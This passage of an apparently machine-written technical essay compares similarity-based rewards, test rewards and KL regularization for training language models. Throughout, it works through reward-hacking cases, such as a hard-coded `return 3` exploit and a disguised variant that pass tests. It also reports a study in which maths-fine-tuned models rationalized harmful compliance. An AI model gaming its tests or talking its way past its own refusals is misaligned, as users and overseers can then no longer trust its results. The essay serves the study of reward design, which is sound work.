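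Similarity may work better for repairing bugs than for writing programs from scratch because the surrounding code rules out most alternatives. A developer's patch shows which lines in which file needed changing, so a model that changes the same lines is at least working in the right place. A self-contained problem has many more possible solutions, so a program's distance from one person's solution is a weaker signal of whether it works.

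### Better ways of measuring similarity

A better measure of similarity, such as one that uses several references, might still discourage strange exploits without penalizing unusual but correct solutions. When Jiang and colleagues used three references instead of one, their 3-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 30.7 to 31.1. Chang and colleagues found that combining references from five sources protected against a poor source but didn't improve on the best one. Their model scored 44.2 when trained with all five, 45.3 with only Tulu 3, a public collection of example answers, and between 34.6 and 42.9 with each of the other four alone.

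How a measure combines references also matters, especially for code. BLEU counts a word sequence as a match if it occurs in any of the references, so an output can score well by joining parts of different solutions. Suppose the references are `return sorted(items)[0]` and `return min(items)`. The line `return min(items)[0]` gets a perfect BLEU score of 1, because every run of one to four tokens in it occurs in at least one reference and it is as long as the longer reference. But the line crashes on a list of numbers because it tries to take the first element of the smallest number. Scoring the output against each reference separately and keeping the higher score avoids this problem.

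Another approach is to compare the structure of programs. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, trained a model to repair security flaws, for which large collections of tests and working environments are rarely available. They argue that rewarding text similarity penalizes valid patches written in a different way. They also distrust language models as judges here, because even strong ones often fail to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Their reward is instead the average of four scores:

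reward = (BLEU + syntax similarity + data-flow similarity + control-flow similarity) / 4

Syntax similarity compares the grammatical structure of the two programs. Data flow is how values pass from one variable to another, and control flow is the order in which statements can run. A patch that doesn't parse receives no reward.

This should reduce the penalty for cosmetic differences, but it doesn't solve the problem of near-copies. The reference `return sorted(items)[0]` and the wrong `return sorted(items)[1]` have the same data flow and control flow, and differ in structure by only one number. The correct `return min(items)` has a different structure. The formulas for syntax and data flow also measure only how much of the reference appears in the patch, so extra code doesn't lower those scores. Models have exploited similar gaps in measures of word overlap by padding their answers.

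The evaluation has a related weakness, because it uses CodeBLEU, which also compares a patch with the reference. Yang and colleagues report CodeBLEU scores 37 and 34 per cent higher than those of earlier systems on two benchmarks. In a separate human evaluation, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o.

For ordinary language, researchers can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used this method to train a model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. If s is the similarity between the embeddings of the output and the reference, the reward for meaning is

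R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) otherwise

They set τ to roughly the level the model had reached after a short period of supervised training, so only better outputs received a reward. The headlines then shared fewer word sequences with the references than those of a model trained by supervised fine-tuning, but language-model judges preferred them, with a win rate 16.1 per cent higher. For this task, at least, a reward can favour outputs that share a reference's meaning, whether or not they share its wording.

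Comparing meaning also created a loophole. The embedding model handles several languages, so an answer that mixed Tibetan with Chinese could score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added 1 to the reward for answers written entirely in the right language and multiplied the meaning score by 1.5. They call the language check a hard constraint, but a mixed-language answer could still earn more than one in the right language. With a perfect meaning score, the mixed answer would earn 1.5, while an answer in the right language with a meaning score of 0.3 would earn 1.45.

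Another option is to compare only the parts of the reference that matter, as Jiang and colleagues did with the key-word reward described earlier. The key words made up about 15 per cent of each reference answer, which left most of the wording free. With this reward, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8, higher than with either the reward model or BLEU. To check whether this reduced variety, they had 3-billion-parameter models answer each prompt five times and measured the overlap between the answers. The overlap was 24.0 with their method and 23.9 with a reward model, so the answers were about equally varied.

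Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, reached a similar conclusion about reasoning. They trained models on multiple-choice medical questions that require several linked facts, such as a symptom, the disease behind it and the drug that treats it. They always rewarded the correct answer. Adding a reward for similarity to an expert explanation written by another language model worked less well than adding one for mentioning the facts needed to reach the answer. Kansal and Jha suggest that rewarding similarity to the whole explanation encouraged "aesthetic mimicry" over sound reasoning.

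Selecting the important facts works when a correct answer has to contain them. A medical explanation that never mentions the disease is probably incomplete, whatever its style. Code rarely has required contents of this kind. Finding the smallest item requires neither `sorted` nor `min`, so choosing `sorted` as the reference's key word would again favor one method.

### Rewarding similarity only when the output is correct

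All these measures can still reward a wrong answer for resembling a right one, and adding credit for correctness doesn't necessarily prevent this. In their final design, Kansal and Jha gave 0.1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and up to 1.5 for mentioning the right facts. A wrong answer that mentioned all the facts could score 0.5, while a correct answer that mentioned none would score 0.1.

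Multiplying the two parts makes correctness a condition. In their survey of rewards for software tasks, Masud and colleagues describe a method called Posterior-GRPO, which rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code passes its tests. The same idea applied to similarity might be

reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × similarity)

where "correct" is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to the one-line example and its single test, with the GRPO advantages in two different groups of three.

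| Output | Reward | Advantage in a group of A, B and C | Advantage in a group of the reference, A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1.50 | | +1.26 |
| A: `return min(items)` | 1.35 | +0.81 | −0.08 |
| B: `return sorted(items)[1]` | 0 | −1.41 | |
| C: `return 3` | 1.23 | +0.60 | −1.18 |

The wrong near-copy B now earns no reward, which removes the worst fault of the similarity reward, and the correct solution A ranks highest of the three. But the exploit C passes the test, so it earns nearly as much as A, and similarity now does almost nothing to discourage it. C's advantage is +0.60, compared with +0.71 from the test alone and −1.22 from similarity alone.

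It returns when every output in the group passes. The rewards then differ only in similarity, and dividing by the standard deviation restores those differences to full size. Training strongly discourages C, but it also strongly favours the reference solution and gives A a slightly negative advantage. Replacing the 0.5 in the formula with 0.01 would leave these advantages unchanged. As a model improves, more of its groups consist entirely of passing outputs. Such groups provide no training signal under a test-based reward, but this reward uses them to train the model to write more like the developers.

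Developers can avoid this by leaving out the division by the standard deviation or by skipping prompts on which every output passes. The reward would still act as both a brake and a tax, because it favors the reference over A as well as A over the exploit, C. The similarity ratio is 1 for the reference, 0.70 for A and 0.45 for C, so A's score is closer to the exploit's than to the reference's. With KL regularization at β = 0.1, the reward in the table multiplies the odds of A over C by about 3.5 and the odds of the reference over A by about 4.5. Changing the weight on similarity moves both figures in the same direction. The test can't separate these three outputs, so their ranking depends only on how similar each is to one developer's line.

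A threshold that gave the same reward to every passing output with a ratio above 0.6 would treat A and the reference equally and give C nothing. But it would also exclude correct solutions that looked less like the developer's, and a model could learn to disguise the exploit. For example, the line `return sorted([3])[0]` ignores the list and always returns 3, so it passes the test. Its similarity ratio is 0.82, higher than A's, so it would also exceed the threshold. Under the formula above, it would earn 1.41, more than the correct solution.

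Rewarding similarity only when an output is correct also removes one of the main practical reasons for using it. According to Masud and colleagues, PPO-Coder, an earlier system for writing programs, added structural similarity to its test-based reward because too few attempts passed for the model to learn much from tests alone. Multiplying similarity by correctness can't solve that problem, because when every output fails, they all earn zero, however close some are to the reference. To keep this benefit, developers would have to reward similarity in failed attempts early in training and stop once enough attempts passed.

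They would also have to run the tests, which requires the containers they had hoped to avoid by using similarity. Once the tests can run, adding a better test helps more than adding similarity. The second test suggested earlier, with a different smallest item, would expose both the disguised exploit and the plain one.

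## What happens under distribution shift

Most of the evidence so far comes from models tested on the kind of task they trained on. In use, models also encounter situations that differ from their training, which researchers call distribution shift. Users may bring new kinds of task, the reference solutions may be wrong or out of date, or the model may become better than the people who wrote them. Similarity rewards work better under some of these changes than others.

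### New kinds of task

Wei and colleagues trained their Llama model only to repair bugs, rewarding textual similarity to developers' patches. To test whether it had learned anything beyond writing such patches, they compared it with the original model and with their fine-tuned one on five other kinds of task.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuned | Trained on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
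| BigCodeBench-Hard, from instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completing code | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting its output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict marking | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient marking | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The model trained on similarity did at least as well as the original on every line, which counts against the simple claim that such rewards don't generalize. But the gain on MATH comes mostly from formatting. Strict marking accepted only answers in the format the prompt asked for, which only this model used consistently. Lenient marking also accepted boxed answers, and this reduced the gain from 10.5 points to 2.8.

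Formatting also explains much of the fine-tuned model's apparent decline. Wei and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning lowered average performance. With the five kinds of task weighted equally, fine-tuning lowers the average from 63.2 to 61.8 under strict marking but raises it from 64.7 to 65.4 under lenient marking. The model trained on similarity averages 68.5 under both.

The reward may have transferred well because it compared only the patch and didn't constrain the reasoning. In one example from Wei and colleagues, the trained model considers several ways of writing a simple function before settling on a loop. But they didn't run the same tests on a model trained with a different reward, so we can't tell how much of the transfer came from rewarding similarity rather than from practice at reasoning. The benchmarks also measure only whether an answer is right, so a model that had become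 less inventive would score just as well as long as conventional solutions worked.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better than fine-tuning?

These results fit a well-known claim from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025). Chu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did worse when synthetic tasks changed, while models trained by reinforcement learning improved. However, they rewarded correct outcomes rather than similarity to a reference solution. A similarity reward should bring the same benefit if reinforcement learning generalizes because models learn from their own attempts, but it may not if the benefit comes from accepting any correct method.

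Later work has weakened the claim about fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning if the data are suitable. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes data suitable by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths and testing it on twelve tasks outside maths. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct solution per question did less well.

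But reinforcement learning had sampled eight attempts per question. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, the gap almost closed. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts closed the rest, perhaps because many of them contained sound intermediate steps. The best mixture of data beat reinforcement learning, but nine tenths of it came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. So the experiment shows only that fine-tuning can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, not that developers can do without reinforcement learning.

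Variety seems to be part of the explanation. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the method in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often and more successfully on questions outside maths.

Hou and colleagues' mathematical analysis makes the same point in a simplified setting. Each training question has several correct answers, each reached by a different method, while each shifted question can be solved by only one method. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer learns all the methods equally and handles every shifted question. Fine-tuning handles only the shifted questions whose method was common in the training examples. The analysis does not cover similarity rewards, but the good result for reinforcement learning depends on rewarding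 any correct answer, which a reward for matching one stored method would not do. A model trained with such a reward could do well on familiar questions and then fail on those that need a different method.

The length of training also affects generalization. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 worked maths solutions. After one pass through the data, it had improved at maths but gained little elsewhere, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, its score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent, and on programming from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent. A fine-tuned baseline can therefore look poor at generalizing because its training was short or its data were narrow, which may be true of the baseline in the table above.

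### References that are wrong or out of date

When a reference is wrong, the correct answer earns no reward and a particular wrong answer earns full reward. How much damage this does depends on whether the model can predict the error from the prompt.

Suppose the reward is 1 for matching the stored answer, and 10 per cent of the stored answers are wrong. If the errors follow a pattern, for instance because every question on one topic came from a careless source, the model can learn to reproduce them. It would then earn full reward with a true accuracy of 90 per cent. A model that answered every question correctly would earn an average of only 0.9, so training would push it towards the errors.

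Now suppose the same number of errors fall at random. Nothing in the prompt indicates which stored answers are wrong. On any kind of question, the correct answer matches the stored one 90 per cent of the time, and no other answer can match it more than 10 per cent of the time, so answering correctly still earns the most reward on average. The average reward can't exceed 0.9 on new questions, but true accuracy can reach 100 per cent. The model may memorize some wrong answers if it trains on the same prompts many times, but they don't form a rule it could apply to other questions. In GRPO, many of the prompts with wrong stored answers have no effect, because none of the model's outputs match the stored answer.

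Gupta and Joshi distinguish between systematic and random errors in checkers, and Egashira and colleagues showed that models readily learn the systematic kind. Real collections of references probably contain both. A typing mistake in an answer key is close to random, whereas a developer's bad habit recurs across a whole project, and the model can recognize the project from the code in the prompt.

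Outdated references are a predictable kind of error, because old code is often recognizable. For example, a Python patch from 2016 might use the name `collections.Mapping`. Python had moved it to `collections.abc.Mapping` in 2012, but the old name worked until version 3.10 removed it in 2021. The new form has a *difflib* ratio of 0.90 to the old one, so a similarity reward favours the old form, which now crashes. An execution-based reward would catch this if the tests ran on a current version of Python. If they ran on the version the project used in 2016, both forms might pass, and the reward would score them equally.

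The model may still learn to write old code for old projects and new code for new ones, which is what a user would want. Problems arise when the prompt gives no clue to the date, or when the change came after the newest reference. No reward computed on old data can prepare a model for a change that hasn't happened yet. Once the change happens, a developer can rerun tests in the new environment but has to rewrite each outdated reference.

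Chang and colleagues measured how much reference quality matters in chat. With one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU matched users' choices between two answers more than 72 per cent of the time. With references from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the match rate fell to 60.9 per cent, worse than always choosing the longer answer. Guessing would match about 50 per cent of the time, so the weak references removed roughly half of BLEU's advantage over guessing.

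A strong model doesn't always write useful references, however. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement was 69.5 per cent, probably because they were about 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the models that wrote references, agreement tended to be lower when the difference in length was greater (correlation −0.78).

Poor solutions can also harm skills that the training data do not cover, at least in fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on two sets of short solutions to the same maths questions. Its programming score, initially 37.5 per cent, rose to 40.3 per cent after training on model-written solutions that a program had checked, but fell to 20.4 per cent after training on human-written solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. The two sets also differed in style, so missing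 steps may not fully explain the difference.

### When the model surpasses its references

Even random errors in the reference answers become a bigger problem as a model improves. Suppose 5 per cent of the references are wrong at random, and the model's own mistakes never happen to match them. When the model is right 60 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of the outputs that get no reward are correct answers compared with a wrong reference. That share rises to about half at 95 per cent accuracy and to more than four fifths at 99 per cent.

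A reward that compares whole solutions penalizes any improvement on the references, even when the references are correct. This mattered less when models were clearly worse at programming and mathematics than the people who wrote the references, but in some fields they no longer are.

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had sought a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding one for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers checked, simplified and clarified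 the result.

Before that month, the best available reference would have been an older algorithm, so a similarity reward would have scored the new one below a copy of the old one. Tests would not have detected the improvement either. The older deterministic algorithm takes time proportional to n α(n), where α(n) grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Both algorithms return a correct tree, and timing them couldn't show which is linear in theory, so someone would have to check the mathematical argument.

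Open problems have no reference solution. On the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. According to Aaronson, both proofs came with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify, and Anthropic's established a stronger bound than OpenAI's. If a developer had used OpenAI's proof as the reference, a similarity reward would have scored Anthropic's stronger result below a copy of OpenAI's.

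Yang and colleagues' survey of training beyond human supervision separates rewards that depend on a reference from those based on consequences, such as the result of running a program or whether a formal checker accepts a proof. With a formal checker, a model can be rewarded for a proof that nobody has written before, but someone still has to state the theorem correctly, and many tasks have no formal statement. These discoveries don't show which rewards were used to train the models behind them, so they aren't evidence that a model trained on similarity would have failed. They show only that a reward tied to existing solutions could not have been used to identify the successes.

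Unfamiliar solutions are harder for people to understand. In October 2026, OpenAI released a Lean-verified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the proof the night it was released and wrote that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics" (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Almost nobody yet understood any of the hundreds of results released with it. A preference for familiar solutions would make such work easier to follow. The lack of understanding is mainly a loss to mathematics when a program has verified the proof, but it would also be a risk in software that nobody can verify.

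### Using references as hints

Developers can use a reference solution without rewarding similarity to it, by showing the model part of the solution as a hint, letting it finish in its own way, and rewarding it for being correct. Two teams tried this in 2026 on maths problems the model rarely solved. On such problems, ordinary reinforcement learning has few correct solutions to reward.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model the first 80 per cent of the sentences in a human solution as a hint and asked it to solve the problem itself. On 4,428 olympiad problems, with 64 attempts at each, the model solved 5.85 per cent only with the hints. Some of this was luck, since it solved another 3.61 per cent only without them. The net gain was 2.2 percentage points.

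Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the hard problems, with and without hints, before reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. This fine-tuning raised the final scores slightly, from 67.1 to 70.0 per cent on AIME 2024, from 60.5 to 61.6 on AIME 2025 and from 39.8 to 40.3 on a harder benchmark. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions gave much worse results, even after reinforcement learning, so the model benefited from the ideas in the references but not from copying their text.

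How much of the reference to reveal is a separate problem. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, compare the solutions that hints produce with an ideal, which is the model's own distribution of correct solutions. They prove that the best hint is approximately the one that maximizes

d × S

where d is the probability that the model completes the hint with a correct solution different from the reference, and S is the surprisal of the rest of the reference, meaning the negative logarithm of its probability under the model. A long hint raises d but lowers S, because little is left to write. If a short hint gives d = 0.2 and S = 100, and a long one gives d = 0.6 and S = 20, the products are 20 and 12. The short hint is better even though it succeeds a third as often.

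In their method, the program that chooses the hint length gets no credit when the model reproduces the reference exactly, and the most credit when the model succeeds after seeing little of the reference. This is nearly the opposite of a similarity reward, though it applies to the choice of hint and not to the model's answer.

Wang and colleagues used hints only when all eight ordinary attempts at a problem had failed. They compared three ways of adding a correct solution to the group, using a 4-billion-parameter model and five competitions with 30 problems each.

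| What they added | Solved in at least one of 12 attempts | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The reference itself | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| Correct solutions from extra attempts, if any | 60.0% | 34.0% |
| Solutions continued from part of the reference, if any, otherwise the reference | 67.3% | 41.1% |

Ordinary GRPO solved 64.0 per cent of the 150 problems in at least one of 12 attempts. Adding the reference itself lowered the total by 11 problems, while using hints raised it by five. A rival method that also used partial references came within one problem of the best result, so the evidence supports hints in general more than this way of choosing them.

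A wrong or outdated reference should also do less harm as a hint, because the model's answer still has to pass the check. But both teams checked the final answer against a stored one. The model can therefore solve a problem differently from the reference but must reach the same conclusion, and these methods can't supply a reward for an open problem.

### Caution after a shift

The safety argument for rewarding similarity depends on habits learned from trusted solutions remaining safe in new situations. Some probably do, such as checking input before using it, which is sensible in almost any program. Other habits are safe only in the setting where the developer worked. In the training data of Wei and colleagues, for example, every bug report came with a patch that a project had accepted. A model that replied that the report was mistaken, or asked for more information, would presumably have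 received the penalty for the wrong format. It could therefore learn to always change the code. That habit is harmless when each prompt contains a real bug and a person reviews the result, but dangerous in an agent with direct access to a running system.

In early experiments, the model picked up a habit of editing every file it saw, a small example of behaviour that was familiar to the model but not cautious.

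No published experiment seems to measure how training on similarity affects a model's safety after a shift. The transfer tests by Wei and colleagues measure only ability. A direct test would train one copy of a model with a similarity reward and another with an execution-based reward, give both unfamiliar tasks that offer a harmful shortcut, and count how often each takes it.

In the nearest measurement, Ren and colleagues gave harmful requests to models they had fine-tuned only on maths. After training on solutions with long reasoning, the models complied much more often. They would begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then answer. This kind of rationalization appeared in 67.3 per cent of responses, compared with 6.3 per cent before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to persist through obstacles and treated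 their own refusal as another obstacle. Persistence is useful in maths, and nobody had selected the examples for anything harmful.

When the training data contained the same final solutions without the long reasoning, the figure was 31.0 per cent and safety declined much less. A similarity reward also compares only the final solution. But the model still reasons before it writes that solution, and the reward does not directly limit the habits it develops while reasoning.

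## KL regularization as an explicit brake

Unlike a similarity reward, KL regularization directly limits how a model reasons, because the penalty applies to every token the model writes. Developers add it deliberately to keep a model close to behaviour they already know, and they can choose how close. But that behaviour is the base policy's, and it may differ from what a trusted developer would do.

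### What each brake charges for

KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the base policy writes an output with probability p and the trained model always writes it, the divergence is log(1/p). In the one-line example, the base policy wrote `return min(items)` 80 per cent of the time, the reference solution 10 per cent, the hard-coded exploit 9 per cent and the wrong near-copy 1 per cent. For each output, the table shows the KL divergence of a model that always writes it.

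| Output | KL cost in nats | Similarity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A: `return min(items)`, correct | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Reference solution | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| C: `return 3`, the exploit | 2.41 | 0.45 |
| B: `return sorted(items)[1]`, wrong | 4.61 | 0.96 |

The novel correct solution has the lowest KL penalty but only the third-highest similarity to the reference. The near-copy has a high penalty because the base policy rarely makes that mistake. But the exploit has almost the same penalty as the reference solution, because the base policy writes them about equally often. The KL penalty depends on how likely an output is under the base policy, and likely outputs can include cheating.

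| | Similarity reward | KL regularization |
|---|---|---|
| What the output is tied to | One stored solution for each prompt | The base policy's whole distribution of outputs |
| What counts as distance | Difference in wording, structure or meaning | How much more probable the model's outputs have become |
| Can several correct methods be cheap? | Only if they resemble the reference | Yes, if the base policy already uses them |
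| Can developers set the strength? | Only by mixing it with another reward | Yes, through β or a fixed budget in nats |
| What it misses | Wrong near-copies, and anything outside the submitted solution | Exploits and errors that the base policy finds plausible |

The KL penalty's effect depends heavily on its strength, β. Suppose the base policy almost never solves a problem, but once in a million attempts it writes an exploit that passes the test. Under the KL-regularized optimum derived earlier, the exploit's share of attempts rises to about three in a million at β = 1, 2.2 per cent at β = 0.1 and 99.8 per cent at β = 0.05.

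### The Bayesian case for the penalty

Korbak and colleagues interpret the KL-regularized optimum as a Bayesian update of the base policy, and on that basis they credit the success of KL-regularized training to its target distribution rather than to reward maximization. They point out that maximizing reward alone makes language models less fluent and less varied. They also cite Generative Distributional Control, which moves a model towards a target distribution without maximizing a reward and gets results comparable to those of KL-regularized training.

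For a strict requirement, such as passing a test, the update only removes the failing outputs. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of log(1/s) nats from the base policy, where s is the base policy's success rate. That is 0.01 nats in the one-line example, and 4.6 if the base policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts. No other policy that always passes is closer to the base policy.

Researchers still use this view. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which concerns agents that developers can use only as black boxes, includes a proof of the same equivalence. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. The view also takes the reward as given, so the update does not eliminate an exploit that passes the test.

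### How far a model can safely drift

When the reward is flawed, more training eventually makes a model worse. The standard measurement of this effect, known as over-optimization, comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then trained language models to please the smaller ones. The score from the large model, which served as the true reward, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

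R = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL

with a and b fitted to the data. This curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. It returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, so a developer who goes well past the peak can lose everything that training gained.

A KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off. In runs with different penalties, the true reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the base policy. The penalty had much the same effect as ending training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines the safety of models trained to predict text, accepts the Bayesian interpretation but also concludes that explicit penalties often offer little benefit over early stopping.

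The same amount of KL divergence can also correspond to different changes in behaviour. Choosing the best of 1,000 sampled outputs produces a divergence of only 5.9 nats, while reinforcement learning uses far more to achieve a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL limit.

Over-optimization can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's preferences.

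A newer result helps developers choose a budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the improvement in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL budget. In their simplified model, training amounts to picking the best of many random candidates with the help of noisy comparisons. A larger budget allows a more selective choice, but selectivity is useful only if the data can tell the candidates apart. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, so the useful budget roughly doubles. The achievable improvement grows by only about 41 per cent.

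Aouad and colleagues tested this on up to 300,000 comparisons, with preferences from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The formula doesn't give a budget for similarity rewards, which use no preference data.

### Rare outputs with very large rewards

Even a small KL budget can allow a lot of reward hacking if some outputs have extremely high rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true usefulness and an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

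Suppose a faulty reward model gives a score of 1 million to an output that the base policy writes once in 100 million attempts. A model that writes it once in 10,000 attempts gains 100 points of average reward, while its KL divergence from the base policy is less than 0.001 nats. Its other outputs are as good as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward this way while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy and being no more useful.

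If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, loosening the KL penalty makes the best policy more useful without limit, provided usefulness itself has no upper limit. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. A search for high-scoring nonsense raised one model's score from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24, with text so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add about 13 nats to the KL divergence. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice, so they don't think KL regularization alone explains why training on imperfect rewards has worked.

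Similarity rewards avoid this failure because they have an upper limit. If the highest possible reward is 1, an output that appears once in 10,000 attempts can add at most 0.0001 to the average. Test results also have an upper limit, as does the log-probability of a reference answer, which can't rise above zero. But an upper limit doesn't prevent ordinary reward hacking, because the hard-coded `return 3` still gets the full reward of 1 every time the test runs.

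KL divergence also charges relatively little for behaviour that the base policy almost never shows. If a model takes an action 1,000 times as often as the base policy, each occurrence contributes log 1,000, or 6.9, to the divergence. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend the chi-squared divergence, for which the corresponding figure is about 1,000. They assume that the reward and the true goal have a correlation of r under the base policy, and prove that

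gain in true reward ≥ (gain in measured reward − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

with each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. With r = 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the measured reward has to rise by more than 0.44 standard deviations to guarantee a real improvement. With r = 0.5, it has to rise by more than 0.87.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend comparing a policy with the base policy on the situations it leads to, as well as the actions it chooses. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy seemed close to it, but the small differences added up to dangerous glucose levels. The table shows the true reward in that simulation (in thousands) and in a chatbot experiment.

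| Training | Diabetes simulation | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No regularization | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL, comparing actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, comparing actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL, comparing situations and actions | −48.9 | not applicable |
| Chi-squared, comparing situations and actions | −47.6 | not applicable |

Ordinary KL regularization prevented the collapse in both cases, but in the diabetes simulation it didn't improve on the base policy. Most of the further gain in that simulation came from comparing the situations the policies reach rather than their actions, and the choice of divergence mattered much less. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they can differ for a coding agent, because a series of ordinary-looking commands may leave a project in a state that the base policy would rarely produce.

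### What an imitator cannot rule out

KL regularization limits how far an agent diverges from the base policy, but safety depends on how far it diverges from the people the base policy imitates. Suppose those people never press a certain button, while the base policy and the agent both press it with probability 0.001. The agent's divergence from the base policy is zero, and the people's divergence from the base policy is only 0.001 nats. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something they would never do.

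Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that this gap can make a KL limit ineffective in new situations. Their imitator, ξ, is an idealized Bayesian learner. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and gives shorter programs more weight. Suppose an event E happens for the first time after a history h. For any value v below the highest that the agent could expect to achieve, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

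KL(π ‖ ξ) < (d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v ξ(h))) / log 2

K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, U is the agent's goal, and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history. The constant d covers the code for planning. Therefore, if the goal and the event are simple to describe, a nearly optimal policy can be close to the imitator, even if the people it imitates would never act that way.

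The reason is that two explanations fit people's past behaviour equally well: they will go on acting as they always have, or they will do so only until E happens and then pursue U as effectively as possible. The imitator can prefer the first only because its program is shorter. If the second needs 20 more bits, it keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent can therefore switch to the second for a one-time KL penalty of at most about 14 nats, which is within the theorem's bound, and then follow it indefinitely.

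More training data helps very little. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because more data leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. KL divergence still has an advantage over some alternatives, such as total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes. A finite KL limit rules out anything the base policy gives zero probability, but a total variation limit doesn't. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward, even if the base policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation.

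To look for this effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B served as the base policy and also played the student. The reward was a sentiment score between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies. The agent's design limited its KL divergence from the base policy to 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

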